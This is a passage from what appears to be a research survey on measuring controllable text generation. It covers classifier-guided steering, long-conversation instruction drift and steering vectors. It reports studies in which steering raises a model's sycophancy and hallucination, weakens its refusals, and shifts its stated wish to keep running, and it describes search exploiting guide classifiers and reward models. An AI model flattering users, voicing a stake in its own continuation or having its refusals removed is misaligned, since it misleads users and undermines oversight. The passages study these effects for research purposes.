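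The generators were also worse at producing neutral stories than positive or negative ones. The correction uses a single success rate for all three targets, so it can hide a model's poor results on neutral stories if it does well on the other two. Splitting the sample by target sentiment would reveal this, but with 100 labels per model, only about 30 would be for neutral requests. If the model succeeded on half of those, the 95% interval would be plus or minus 18 points.

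## Systems steered by one classifier and scored by another

None of the three models in the story test used a classifier while writing, so a classifier's mistakes could distort the scores but not the stories. Many control methods do use one, including PPLM, FUDGE and best-of-ten selection. These methods search for text that the classifier rates highly, and some of that text gets its high rating by mistake. Scoring the output with the same classifier is circular, because every such mistake counts as a success. Most researchers therefore score with a separate classifier, which helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

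### How a search collects mistakes

Suppose that a model writes 1,000 texts, of which 200 are positive. The guiding classifier accepts 180 of those 200, and also 80 of the other 800. A system that keeps only the accepted texts ends up with 260, of which 180, or 69%, are really positive. The measured success rate depends on the scoring classifier:

| Scoring classifier | Real successes accepted | Failures accepted | Measured success |
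|---|---|---|---|
| The guiding classifier itself | 180 of 180 | 80 of 80 | 100% |
| A separate one with unrelated errors | 162 of 180 | 8 of 80 | 65% |
| A separate one that shares half of the guide's false positives | 162 of 180 | 40 of 80 | 78% |

On the original 1,000 texts, both separate classifiers could have a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. After selection, the one that shares the guide's mistakes has a false positive rate of 50%. This is another reason to measure a classifier's error rates on each system's own output.

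### Guiding and scoring classifiers in dialogue

In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) reported both kinds of score for a chatbot. They steered DialoGPT, a 345-million-parameter model trained on Reddit conversations, towards six attributes: positive, negative, question, business, sport, and science and technology. One method was PPLM. Another used adapters, small modules added to each layer and trained on replies PPLM had produced. Every system, including unsteered DialoGPT, generated ten replies and kept the one the guiding classifier rated highest.

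The guiding classifier put PPLM's success at 73.28%, and the external classifiers put it at 49.54%. For the adapters, the figures were 96.52% and 70.01%. These averages suggest a gap of about 25 points, but they are probably not comparable. The researchers had no external classifier for questions, and the external averages are close to what one gets by counting that attribute as zero. Madotto and colleagues give separate scores in their supplement, and averaging the five attributes that have both kinds of score makes the gap much smaller:

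| System | Guiding classifier | External classifier | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered DialoGPT | 51.6% | 44.3% | 7 |
| PPLM | 72.5% | 62.9% | 10 |
| Adapters | 96.0% | 83.4% | 13 |

Part of the remaining gap comes from the classifiers' different definitions of "positive." The steering classifier's target was the "very positive" class in a five-class dataset. It accepted only 48.3% of PPLM's positive replies, while the external classifier accepted 75.1%.

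Human raters compared the systems in pairs on 30 dialogues per attribute, judging whether one reply, both or neither showed the attribute. Depending on the comparison, they found it in 21% to 32% of unsteered replies, 46% to 54% of PPLM's and 75% to 79% of the adapters'. The guiding classifier's scores over the same six attributes were at least 17 points higher for every system. In this experiment, the circular score therefore exaggerated how often control succeeded, but it measured the improvements fairly well and did not exaggerate them. PPLM gained about 23 points over unsteered DialoGPT by the classifier's scores and 24 by the raters' averages, while the adapters gained about 45 by the classifier's scores and 51 by the raters'.

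The adapters also relied on a narrow vocabulary, with "horrible", "terrible" and "garbage" among the most frequent words specific to negative replies. When someone planned to go hiking with friends, the negative adapter generated a reply that called the plan a good idea and then expressed sympathy that they were "stuck in the slum of trash". A second sentiment classifier would probably also label this reply negative, correctly, but it wouldn't detect that the reply makes no sense.

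### How much of the gap comes from steering

Two classifiers can disagree about any text, so a gap between their scores does not prove that a method exploited the classifier guiding it. *Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) is a useful comparison. Its method repeatedly proposes a change to one word and tends to keep changes that improve a combined score for fluency and sentiment. The guide and the external judge were separate BERT classifiers, both trained on Yelp reviews.

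On 20-token continuations, the success rate was 96.3% according to the guide and 65.9% according to the external classifier, a gap of 30 points. The researchers also applied both classifiers to text from PPLM, which had used a different guide, and the rates were 74.5% and 57.6%, a gap of 17 points. By this rough comparison, a little under half of the original gap comes from steering the text towards the same classifier that scored it.

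A rewriting task shows the effect more directly. The system had to change how much control a character seems to have, for example by turning "Mary needed new shoes" into "Mary got new shoes". Mireshghallah and colleagues measured success with a trained classifier and with a list of verbs, and used each as the guide in turn:

| Guide | Success by the classifier | Success by the verb list |
|---|---|---|
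| None (original sentences) | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| Classifier | 96.5% | 69.0% |
| Verb list | 23.1% | 86.0% |
| Both | 90.2% | 89.4% |

The rewritten text scored higher on whichever measure had guided the rewriting. Steering by the classifier also produced a large gain on the verb list, so the method had learned something more general than the classifier's mistakes. Steering by the verb list produced a much smaller gain on the classifier.

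### Inverting a classifier

A guide can also score something other than the text. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) study a system whose encoder compresses a review into a code of 32 numbers per attribute. Small classifiers predict the attributes from this code, and a component called the injector uses it to adjust the layers of a language model. In training, the model learns to reproduce real reviews from their codes. To write a new review, the system starts with only the requested labels and needs a suitable code. Bing and Shao compare three ways to get one:

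- Classifier inversion adjusts a code in 50 steps until the small classifiers predict the requested labels.
- Reference encoding uses the code of one existing review that already has those labels.
- The prior method uses a small network, trained afterwards, that predicts the average code of reviews with those labels.

If z is the code and p(cₐ | zₐ) is the probability that the classifier for attribute a gives to the requested label cₐ, inversion looks for the z that minimises

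−Σₐ ln p(cₐ | zₐ)

This formula has no term for fluency and nothing that keeps z close to the codes of real reviews. The search can therefore satisfy every classifier with a code unlike any the language model was trained on. On a distance scale where the codes of real reviews average about 1, the inverted codes were at 3.3 to 3.7 and those from the prior method at 0.5 to 0.6. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the injector then changed the activations by 3.3 times their own size in the first layer and 85 times in the last.

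The resulting text either repeated itself, in one case cycling through "class", "kids" and "special", or drifted into unrelated subjects such as city news. The main test was to generate restaurant reviews with a given sentiment, cuisine, tense and gender of writer. Random guessing would get 42.5% of these labels right on average. When scored by the benchmark's official classifiers, inversion got between 41.5% and 46.9% right on four language models. On the same label combinations, the prior method got 67.7% with the smallest GPT-2 and 81.7% with the Llama model.

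Bing and Shao also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, rate 20 texts per method, 60 in total, all written with the smallest GPT-2. It gave one point each for the right sentiment, cuisine and tense:

| Method | Average score out of 3 | Texts rated fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 2.45 | 20 of 20 |
| Reference encoding | 1.90 | 16 of 20 |
| Classifier inversion | 0.80 | 0 of 20 |

Guessing would score about 1.2, the sum of 0.5 for sentiment, 0.2 for the five cuisines and 0.5 for tense. Inversion can fall below this because the judge can label a text as having no sentiment or cuisine, whereas the official classifiers always assign one. With only 20 texts, the average score from random guessing would fall between about 0.84 and 1.56 in 95% of cases, so 0.80 is only just outside that range. The fluency ratings are much clearer. No people rated the texts, so the judge's error rate is unknown.

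### Default labels on broken text

The official classifiers' scores do not always reveal the collapse. The classifiers tend to give degraded text the same labels: negative, male, present tense and a cuisine other than American. If a test requests all labels equally often, these default labels produce only a chance-level score. But one of the benchmark's test sets requests a single combination, a negative, present-tense review of an American restaurant by a man. Three of the four default labels match it, so text that always received the defaults would score 75%.

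Inversion with the Llama model scored 64.2% on this set, averaged over five training runs, compared with 41.3% on the other 39 combinations. By attribute, it scored 100% for gender, 84% for sentiment, 68% for tense and 5% for cuisine. Average perplexity was 1,181, about 27 times that of reference encoding. A reader who saw only the 64.2% could easily conclude that the method works on new combinations.

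In another test, which controlled only sentiment, a classifier trained on film reviews scored inversion at 50.0%, while one trained on Yelp reviews scored the same texts at 91.6%. Bing and Shao attribute the higher score to a default label of positive. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a fixed positive label would have accepted none of the texts meant to be negative, and the Yelp classifier accepted 83% of them, along with 100% of those meant to be positive. The broken texts must have contained something that varied with the requested sentiment, perhaps stray sentiment words. The system had also learned from Yelp reviews, so it may share a mistake with the Yelp classifier, or the texts may have contained some real sentiment that the film classifier missed.

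Bing and Shao's remedy is to replace inversion with the prior method, which predicts an average code and so removes the peculiarities of individual reviews. They confirmed this by averaging the codes of 256 real reviews with the same labels, which worked about as well as the trained network. On new combinations with a medium-sized GPT-2, the prior method scored 61.5%, below the 68.7% of the best published system of that size. Their findings apply to systems built around such codes, and most other methods that use a classifier's gradients include some protection against this failure.

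### What makes a scoring classifier independent

To be independent of the guide, a scoring classifier should have different training data, a different architecture and a different source of labels. Training the two on different examples from the same dataset makes them only weakly independent. Madotto and colleagues trained their topic guide on one part of AG News and the external classifier on another, because they found no other dataset with the same topics. Both could therefore learn the same habits of news writing. *Attribute Alignment* (2021) reports the same difficulty, and its researchers did not train an external topic classifier.

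Giving the scoring classifier a different architecture from the steering classifier reduces the risk that both react alike to strange text, but it does not help when the labels are wrong. Two very different networks can both learn the bias against African-American English in toxicity labels, and new annotators who share that bias would not solve the problem.

An independent classifier can also be inaccurate or score text too high. In *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, Pynadath and Zhang (2025) scored continuations steered toward positive sentiment with their guiding classifier and two external ones. Their own method's average probability of positive sentiment was 0.992 under the guiding classifier, 0.894 under an external classifier trained on the same Yelp data, and 0.975 under one trained on film reviews. The film-review classifier was the more independent of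 the two external ones, yet it gave the higher score. Every target was positive, so a tendency to label neutral text positive could explain this.

Sometimes a separate classifier largely confirms the result. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), an external emotion classifier found a shift in the expected direction in 37 of 40 pairs of texts. This is good evidence that the output changed, but it does not give the true success rate. Lorandi and Belz warn that training a scoring classifier on a single dataset amplifies its bias. They use three classifiers, but even these could share mistakes.

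### Do fluency checks and penalties solve the problem?

Developers of control methods can reply that few methods search without constraints. Madotto and colleagues kept PPLM's penalty for moving away from the original model. They describe PPLM's mixing of the steered and original probabilities as protection against adversarial text, meaning text that fools the classifier. A fluency filter can also discard obvious nonsense.

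The mathematics of selection supports this reply. Choosing the best of n samples can make any text at most n times as likely as before. If the original model produces a certain kind of nonsense once in 10,000 texts, best-of-ten selection produces it at most once in 1,000. The KL divergence from the original model is also small, at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 1.4 for n = 10. Steering with gradients has no such automatic limit, but a penalty can supply one. When Bing and Shao penalised codes far from those of real reviews, inversion rose from 43.0% to 57.5% with the smallest GPT-2 and from 41.5% to 52.9% with the Llama model. Perplexity fell from about 130 to about 20. Their penalty did not close the gap to the prior method, and making it too strong reduced the gain.

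These protections work best against text that the original model would rarely write. They do little about ordinary sentences that the guide misjudges, like the 80 failures in the invented example, all of which came from the unsteered model. Fluency measures can also favour the method that optimises them. *Mix and Match* used BERT to guide fluency and scored better than PPLM on a BERT-based measure, while PPLM, which generates with GPT-2, had much lower perplexity when measured with GPT-2. Human raters preferred *Mix and Match* at 12 and 20 tokens but narrowly preferred PPLM at 50.

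Research on reward models, which predict how much people will like a response, gives some idea of how far a search can safely go. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected responses with the smaller models and scored them with the large one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed

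R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the smaller model. The true score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls, even as the smaller model's score keeps rising. In their reinforcement-learning runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping earlier. It did not produce a better result at the same distance, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings.

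The safe distance also depends on how much the guide has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by only about 2.3. Attribute classifiers learn from labelled texts instead of comparisons, so the exact rule may not carry over, but a penalty that is strong enough for one guide could be too weak for another trained on less data.

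## Control over longer texts and conversations

Most of the texts in these tests were one to five sentences long. A method can do well on such texts and still lose its effect after the first paragraph. Researchers have measured this by generating longer continuations of the usual prompts and by checking whether a chatbot still follows an instruction many turns after receiving it.

### Accuracy between 64 and 512 tokens

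Yang and colleagues had a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters write up to 512 tokens from the Plug and Play openings. A classifier gave each whole text one label. Three of the methods use prefixes: a plain prefix such as "Very positive:", Contrastive Prefixes, which uses prefixes for opposing attributes together, and Air-Decoding, which uses such prefixes to reweight the next-token probabilities. FreeCtrl, included for comparison, has no prefix and changes activations inside the network. The last column adds LaPA², which Yang and colleagues propose as a fix for the prefix methods.

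| Attribute | Method | 64 tokens | 128 | 256 | 512 | 512 with LaPA² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Plain prefix | 67.53% | 70.93% | 68.13% | 64.60% | 73.27% |
| Sentiment | Contrastive Prefixes | 83.73% | 84.80% | 82.53% | 79.07% | 82.67% |
| Sentiment | Air-Decoding | 96.07% | 93.73% | 94.00% | 89.07% | 94.27% |
| Sentiment | FreeCtrl | 94.80% | 94.67% | 97.60% | 98.47% | – |
| Topic | Plain prefix | 70.83% | 72.78% | 71.25% | 70.33% | 72.15% |
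| Topic | Contrastive Prefixes | 88.68% | 83.25% | 77.28% | 69.15% | 73.85% |
| Topic | Air-Decoding | 96.23% | 92.10% | 87.00% | 81.18% | 84.08% |
| Topic | FreeCtrl | 74.43% | 68.10% | 63.98% | 62.95% | – |

All three prefix methods scored lower at 512 tokens than at 64, but by different amounts. Contrastive Prefixes lost almost 20 points on topic, while the plain prefix lost half a point, which could easily be noise. Contrastive Prefixes controlled topic far better than the plain prefix at 64 tokens but slightly worse at 512, so a short test would have ranked the two wrongly for longer texts.

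FreeCtrl's sentiment score rose with length, so the classifier does not simply become stricter with longer texts. But FreeCtrl's text was also much more repetitive than Air-Decoding's, with only 15% of word pairs distinct at 512 tokens, compared with 42%. Repetitive praise is easy to label as positive.

### Late failures that a single label hides

Yang and colleagues also cut Air-Decoding's texts in half and had the classifier label each half separately.

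| Attribute | Length | First half | Second half | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 256 tokens | 94.33% | 91.83% | 94.00% |
| Sentiment | 512 tokens | 92.47% | 74.93% | 89.07% |
| Topic | 256 tokens | 93.45% | 86.05% | 87.00% |
| Topic | 512 tokens | 88.23% | 74.90% | 81.18% |

Sentiment control was nearly as good in the second 128 tokens as in the first, then dropped sharply. The score for the whole text reflects little of this drop. Of the 1,500 sentiment texts with 512 tokens, about 1,336 passed as a whole, but only 1,124 had a second half that passed on its own, so at least 212 texts passed even though their second half failed. If success requires both halves to have the requested sentiment, the rate is between 67.4% and 74.9%, compared with 89% for whole texts.

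Some of the second halves may have been neutral rather than opposite to the target. Neutral text scores about 50% on a test like this, so if every second half was either on target or neutral, a score of 75% would mean about half were neutral.

### Falling attention to the prefix

To compute each new token, a language model assigns a weight to every earlier token, and these attention weights add up to one. If all positions receive the same weight on average, a prefix of m tokens in a sequence of l tokens receives a share of

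m / l

If attention were spread evenly, a four-token prefix would get 4% of it at 100 tokens and 0.8% at 500. Real attention is uneven, but the prefix's share still shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the text's length, as long as each prefix token gets no more than a fixed multiple of the attention that other tokens get. Yang and colleagues measured the attention to the prefix during generation and found that it closely followed a curve of this shape. They call the effect attention dilution.

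LaPA² counteracts it by multiplying the weight of each prefix token by (l/m)^α before rescaling the weights to add up to one. With α = 1/2, the value used for these methods, the prefix's share of the attention still falls, but more slowly. The four-token prefix in the example would get about 17% at 100 tokens and 8% at 500.

The fix restored only part of the lost control. Air-Decoding with LaPA² scored 96.50% on topic at 64 tokens and 84.08% at 512, a fall of 12 points compared with 15 without it. On sentiment, the fall shrank from 7 points to about 3. Perplexity at 512 tokens rose by around half on both tasks. Human raters scored texts with the fix 0.22 and 0.24 points higher for the attribute on a five-point scale, and about the same for fluency. These ratings do not compare short texts with long ones, so they do not confirm that control declines with length.

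Two results also give reason to doubt that dilution is the main cause. FreeCtrl has no prefix to dilute, yet it lost 11 points on topic control. For Air-Decoding, much of the benefit came from a second component of LaPA², which strengthens attention to the prompt. At 256 tokens, strengthening attention to the prefix alone raised sentiment accuracy from 94.00% to 95.40%. Strengthening attention to the prompt as well raised it to 98.07%, although openings like "The potato" carry no sentiment. On topic control, the prefix component added 0.4 points and the prompt component added 1.7.

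The sentiment and topic results come from one small, old model and a single random seed, and no text in the study is longer than 512 tokens. They are good evidence that short tests can miss a loss of control, but they do not show how quickly a current model would lose it.

### Conditions that must hold throughout

Overall sentiment is a property of the whole text, so a restaurant review can be positive despite one complaint about the parking. But a single insult anywhere breaks a ban on insults. A longer text is more likely to break a condition like this, even if the chance of a violation in each sentence stays the same.

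Suppose that a system has a 2% chance of producing an insult in any stretch of 20 tokens, the length of the standard toxicity test. Its success rate on such stretches is 98%. A text of 1,000 tokens contains 50 of them, and if failures are independent, the share of texts with no insult is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

To keep 90% of the longer texts clean, the system would need a failure rate of about 0.2% per stretch.

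Failures are unlikely to be independent. Some prompts are more provocative than others, and an insult becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Suppose that one text in ten comes from a hostile prompt and fails in 20% of its stretches, while the others never fail. The average is still 2% per stretch, but about 90% of the texts are clean. If every text instead had exactly one bad stretch in 50, the average would again be 2%, but no text would be clean. The average rate for short stretches is therefore weak evidence of how many long texts will be free of insults.

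*EvoGenUI-Bench* (2026) gives an example of clustering in real systems, though it tests programming rather than style. Eight models each built and revised user interfaces over five turns, and another language model judged the results. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 74.9% of the turns. If the turns had been independent, it would have passed all five in 23.4% of the tasks, but it did so in 37.3%. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 8.7% and 21.3%. All eight models beat the estimate for independent turns, possibly because some tasks were easier than others. Clustering raised the rate of success over all five turns, but that rate was still far below the rate for single turns.

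A survival curve avoids the assumption of independence by recording how many conversations are still free of failures after each turn. If nᵢ conversations are clean before turn i and dᵢ of them fail at that turn, the share still clean after turn t is

(1 − d₁/n₁) · (1 − d₂/n₂) · … · (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses this measure to test the safety of models that process both images and text. Over ten turns, the share of conversations without an unsafe reply often fell below half for the original models, but stayed higher for models trained with the paper's method.

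Average toxicity, by contrast, can look stable as texts grow. In the LaPA² study, a detoxification method called PREADD, tested on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, averaged 29.7 out of 100 on Perspective API at 64 tokens and 28.0 at 512. Even with a stable average, the longer texts may have been more likely to contain insults. Perspective may also have left the later parts unscored because of its 501-character limit. However, the limit cannot easily explain all the results, because the score of another method, Palette, rose from 22.0 to 43.1 over the same lengths on a different model, Pythia.

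### Early evidence from eight-round conversations

As a conversation goes on, both the model and the user add text, and the user's text is often about subjects unrelated to the original instruction.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested how long a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, keeps its effect. They wrote 100 system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", and had two copies of a chatbot with different system prompts talk to each other for eight rounds. Afterwards, for each round, they replaced the other chatbot's message with a test question and generated a new reply. Short programs, rather than a language model, scored the replies. For the French instruction, the program estimated the probability that the reply was in French.

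On average across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B Chat followed its system prompt less and less over the eight rounds. It also began to follow the other chatbot's instruction, which it could only have picked up from that chatbot's messages. GPT-3.5 showed a similar decline. Both models are long out of date, but later studies still repeat a check at different points in a conversation.

The attention measurements in this experiment do not fully agree with those in the LaPA² study. Li and colleagues plot one attention head from a smaller Llama 2 model. In that head, the system prompt's share of attention stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They note that continuing a single prompt is equivalent to writing one long reply, so by their account attention should stay constant in that case too. Yang and colleagues found a steady decline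 instead. Different models and parts of the network may behave differently, which makes a single explanation for all loss of control unlikely.

### Personas over a hundred rounds

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) ran conversations of more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chats. Seven models, from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. The user interviewed the character in half the conversations and made ordinary requests in the rest, such as for a shortbread recipe or a travel plan for Lyon.

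A language model rated each reply from 1 to 5 for the character's knowledge and style, and for whether it stayed in role. To check these ratings, one of the researchers also rated 50 of the replies. The researcher gave the same score as the language model for 64% of them and a score within one point for 94%.

Ratings were significantly worse from round 7 onwards in the conversations about ordinary tasks, but only in the last rounds of the interviews. The difference remained when the researchers compared conversations with the same number of tokens, so length alone cannot explain it. None of the conversations exceeded the amount of text the models could process. Interview questions keep bringing up the model's role, whereas a request for a recipe makes the model more likely to answer in its usual way.

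The models gradually drifted back toward the way they write without a persona, and some replies reverted to phrases such as "As an AI". As a result, they refused more harmful requests later in the conversation. Losing control over one attribute can therefore improve another, and a test that tracked only safety would not have detected the fading persona. Larger models kept their personas better, but even the largest partly lost them.

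### Instructions over fifty turns

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations. The instructions came from real chat logs and concerned form or style, such as avoiding all pronouns. Each reply had to satisfy every instruction in force at that point.

| Instructions | Average fall from turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
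| One, given at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite performed best of the 11 models. It is a small, inexpensive model, so larger ones from the same period might have done better.

The judge was another language model, GPT-oss-120B. It was tested on answers that other models had written to follow or break a given instruction, and it accepted 88.3% of the compliant answers and rejected 98.8% of the noncompliant ones. It therefore tends to understate how often models comply, but constant error rates would not create a decline over time. The test used only single-turn answers, so the judge's accuracy late in a conversation is unknown.

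When the user replaced an old instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to about its starting level, even at turn 41. The models could still follow a new instruction late in the conversation, but they had more trouble continuing to follow one they had received many turns earlier. After each replacement, accuracy fell faster than it had the first time.

### When control lasts

Some of the strongest results come from shorter conversations. In *CAPITU* (2026), a test in Brazilian Portuguese that adds instructions over three turns, GPT-5-mini followed all of them in 96% of conversations, and Gemini models were still 95% to 96% accurate on the third turn. One large Qwen3 model fell from 92% to 68% over the three turns. In a longer test, *One Battle After Another* (2025), GPT-5 averaged 14 fully successful turns per session, and the weakest model, Llama 4 Maverick, averaged about four. A three-turn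 test would show little difference between a model that lasts five turns and one that lasts 14.

Longer tests can reverse a conclusion. According to *ContextEcho* (2026), earlier work found that models kept their usual assistant persona in coding conversations of up to 15 turns. In coding sessions with thousands of steps, however, *ContextEcho* reports drift across 23 models or configurations, including replies that grew longer and stopped following the required format.

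Sometimes a model loses a requested style because the instruction is no longer in its context window. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) describes a test in which Llama 3 8B could process only 8,192 tokens at once and the software deleted the oldest text first. As judged by GPT-4, the model lost the requested style at turn 36, when the software deleted the system prompt. Repeating the prompt preserved the style but filled the context window by turn 23. Editing the model's weights directly preserved the style without using any of the context window.

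Training can also help models keep following instructions over long conversations. *When Instructions Change* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models lost 16 to 33 points over 30 turns of the SEQUOR test. With StateIF, a method designed for instructions that change during a conversation, the loss was 3 points. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning helped small models keep a persona in longer dialogues, while models trained to imitate examples tended to drift.

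Drift can level off before the instruction loses all effect. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models moved away from the intended behaviour and then settled at a roughly stable distance from it. Reminders changed that distance. Extending the trend from a test that stops while the score is still falling may therefore overstate the eventual loss.

Steering vectors do not depend on an instruction in the text, but they can still fail over many turns. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compared them with a system prompt in 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, measuring the share of replies that were both fluent and about the requested concept. That share fell from 91% to 71% with the system prompt and from 93% to 80% with the paper's new steering method. The new method's replies mentioned the concept more often at the end than at the start, so the decline came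 from replies becoming less fluent. With CAA, an older steering method, the share fell from 36% to 10% because the model got stuck repeating itself. The test covered only five concepts, and the researchers chose each steering method's settings by its performance on the first turn.

Steering can last throughout a single long answer. *VERS* (2026) describes adding a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer to reduce expressions of doubt in a model solving mathematics problems. The effect did not fade over the course of the answers. *VERS* added the vector repeatedly, but *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that for many behaviours a brief intervention at the start is enough to influence the text that follows. Its experiments do not establish whether the effect persists in the model's internal state or in the words the model has already written. If it persists in the words, a user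 could weaken it by changing the subject, and a test on uninterrupted text would not reveal this.

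## Steering vectors moved from multiple-choice tests to free answers

In many experiments with steering vectors, the model reads a question with two options, and the researchers record the probability it assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token, without having it write an answer. This tests a single token, even less text than the 20-token continuations used for toxicity. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have also tested steering vectors on free answers, with results ranging from almost complete control to none.

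### Building and testing a steering vector

A steering vector comes from pairs of examples that differ in one behaviour. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, each pair starts with the same question, in which the user states an opinion. One version ends with the option that agrees and the other with the option that disagrees. The most common method, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), then has three steps:

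1. Run the model on both versions and record the activations at one layer, at the position of the answer letter.
2. Subtract the activations for the disagreeing answer (h⁻) from those for the agreeing answer (h⁺), and average the differences over all N pairs: v = (1/N) · Σ(h⁺ − h⁻).
3. During generation, add the result to the activations at that layer for each new token: h′ = h + αv.

The two versions share a subject, so most of what the model represents about the subject cancels in the subtraction. The number α sets the strength of the steering. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour, and a very large α, positive or negative, damages the text.

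In the usual test, the prompt stops just before the answer letter. One question, which Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, give as an example, offers $1 per correct answer for taking a quiz now or $2 for taking it in a week. "Now" is the short-sighted choice. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the model's raw scores for the matching and opposing letters, the behaviour score is

e^(z⁺) / (e^(z⁺) + e^(z⁻))

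When the two letters have equal raw scores, this is 50%. Steering that raises z⁺ by 1 brings it to 73%. The formula leaves out every other token, so a model that gave 3% of its probability to the matching letter, 1% to the other letter and 96% to gibberish would score 75%.

### The same vectors in both kinds of test

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested CAA both ways on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. For each of seven behaviours, Raj used one set of questions to choose a layer and strength, then tested those settings on new questions. Raj accepted a strength only if accuracy on three knowledge and reasoning benchmarks stayed within a margin of one, three or five percentage points.

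The steering vectors shifted multiple-choice answers towards the intended one by an average of 12.5 points on the first set of questions and 12.4 on a new set, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Avoiding side effects was harder. With the three-point margin, 40 of 55 settings passed both the behaviour test and the benchmarks on new questions. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems not used in the selection, fell by 10 points on average, although only 14 of 56 settings showed a clear drop.

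For the free answers, Raj used the settings from the three-point margin and gave each model 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored every answer from 0 to 4 without information about which model had written it or how Raj had steered that model.

| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
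| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy followed the steering in both directions. Negative steering weakened refusals, but positive steering did not strengthen them, even though the scale left plenty of room above 2.62. Hallucination rose slightly whichever way Raj steered. The vector may have disturbed the model's recall of facts, though part of the rise could be chance because each condition had only about 90 answers.

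Unfamiliar questions probably do not explain the hallucination result. Raj also tested the same vectors on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, with two fixed answers to each. Seven of eight settings moved the model in the intended direction. Choosing between a true and a false answer seems to be a different task from writing an answer.

### Answers that never ended

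Some steered answers reached the limit of about 2,000 tokens before finishing. Raj generated these again with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and 12 still did not finish. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, which left seven of its 24 answers unfinished under negative refusal steering and five of 24 under positive hallucination steering. These 12 were only 2% of all the steered answers in the experiment, but they made up more than a fifth of Llama 3.1's answers under each of those two settings.

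Raj removed each of these answers before scoring, along with the two answers to the same prompt under the other conditions, which left 276 of 288 matched sets. This keeps the comparison fair, but the averages in the table describe only answers that ended. Including the removed answers could not have reversed the fall in refusal. Even if the seven missing steered answers had scored 4 and their unsteered counterparts 0, the average under negative steering would still have been slightly lower than without steering. A multiple-choice test cannot detect this kind of failure because it stops after one token.

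### Vectors built from free answers

Raj's vectors came from answer letters, which may be why some of them worked poorly on prose. Hundia and colleagues built theirs from prose. They had each model answer the same prompt twice, once with a system prompt asking for the behaviour and once with one asking for its opposite. They then removed the system prompts and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each answer.

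These vectors were much more effective. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination rose from 0.26 to 0.98 at the best layer, and sycophancy rose from 0.39 to 0.89. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3.5 9B showed similar gains. The main exception was a stated wish to keep running, which barely changed in Qwen (0.39 to 0.45).

Raj also tested Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of model cannot explain the difference. The source of the vector probably explains some of it. When Hundia and colleagues recorded only the last token of each answer instead of averaging over all its tokens, the best hallucination score for Llama was 0.39. The two studies also set different limits on steering strength. Hundia and colleagues required only that at least 29 of 32 answers be reasonably fluent and did not check whether the model still did well on other tasks, so some of their settings might have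 failed Raj's benchmark test.

Hundia and colleagues used the model's activations to predict whether steering had succeeded on a particular question. When the model chose between two fixed options, the predictions had a correlation of at least 0.92 with the actual results for three of the five behaviours. In free answers, the same method gave inconsistent results across models and behaviours.

### Adapting the layer or the strength

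Most methods steer every prompt at the same layer. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) trained a small network to pick a layer for each prompt. On 13 multiple-choice datasets, CAA moved Llama 2 in the intended direction on 85% of questions with this network, up from 75% without it.

Gadgil and colleagues also report gains in open-ended generation, on one dataset about truthfulness and one about safety. However, their measure there is still a choice between two responses. It compares how probable the model finds a good response and a bad one, each several words long:

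ln p(good response) − ln p(bad response)

The steering score is the rate at which this difference grows with α. A model can come to prefer the better of two responses without writing anything like it. The gains in reliability were also modest. With CAA on Llama 2, the share of prompts that moved in the intended direction rose from 64% to 65% for truthfulness and from 48% to 56% for safety. GPT-5.5 rated text written by the steered models above 4.5 out of 5 for fluency, repetition and coherence, but did not rate it for truthfulness or safety.

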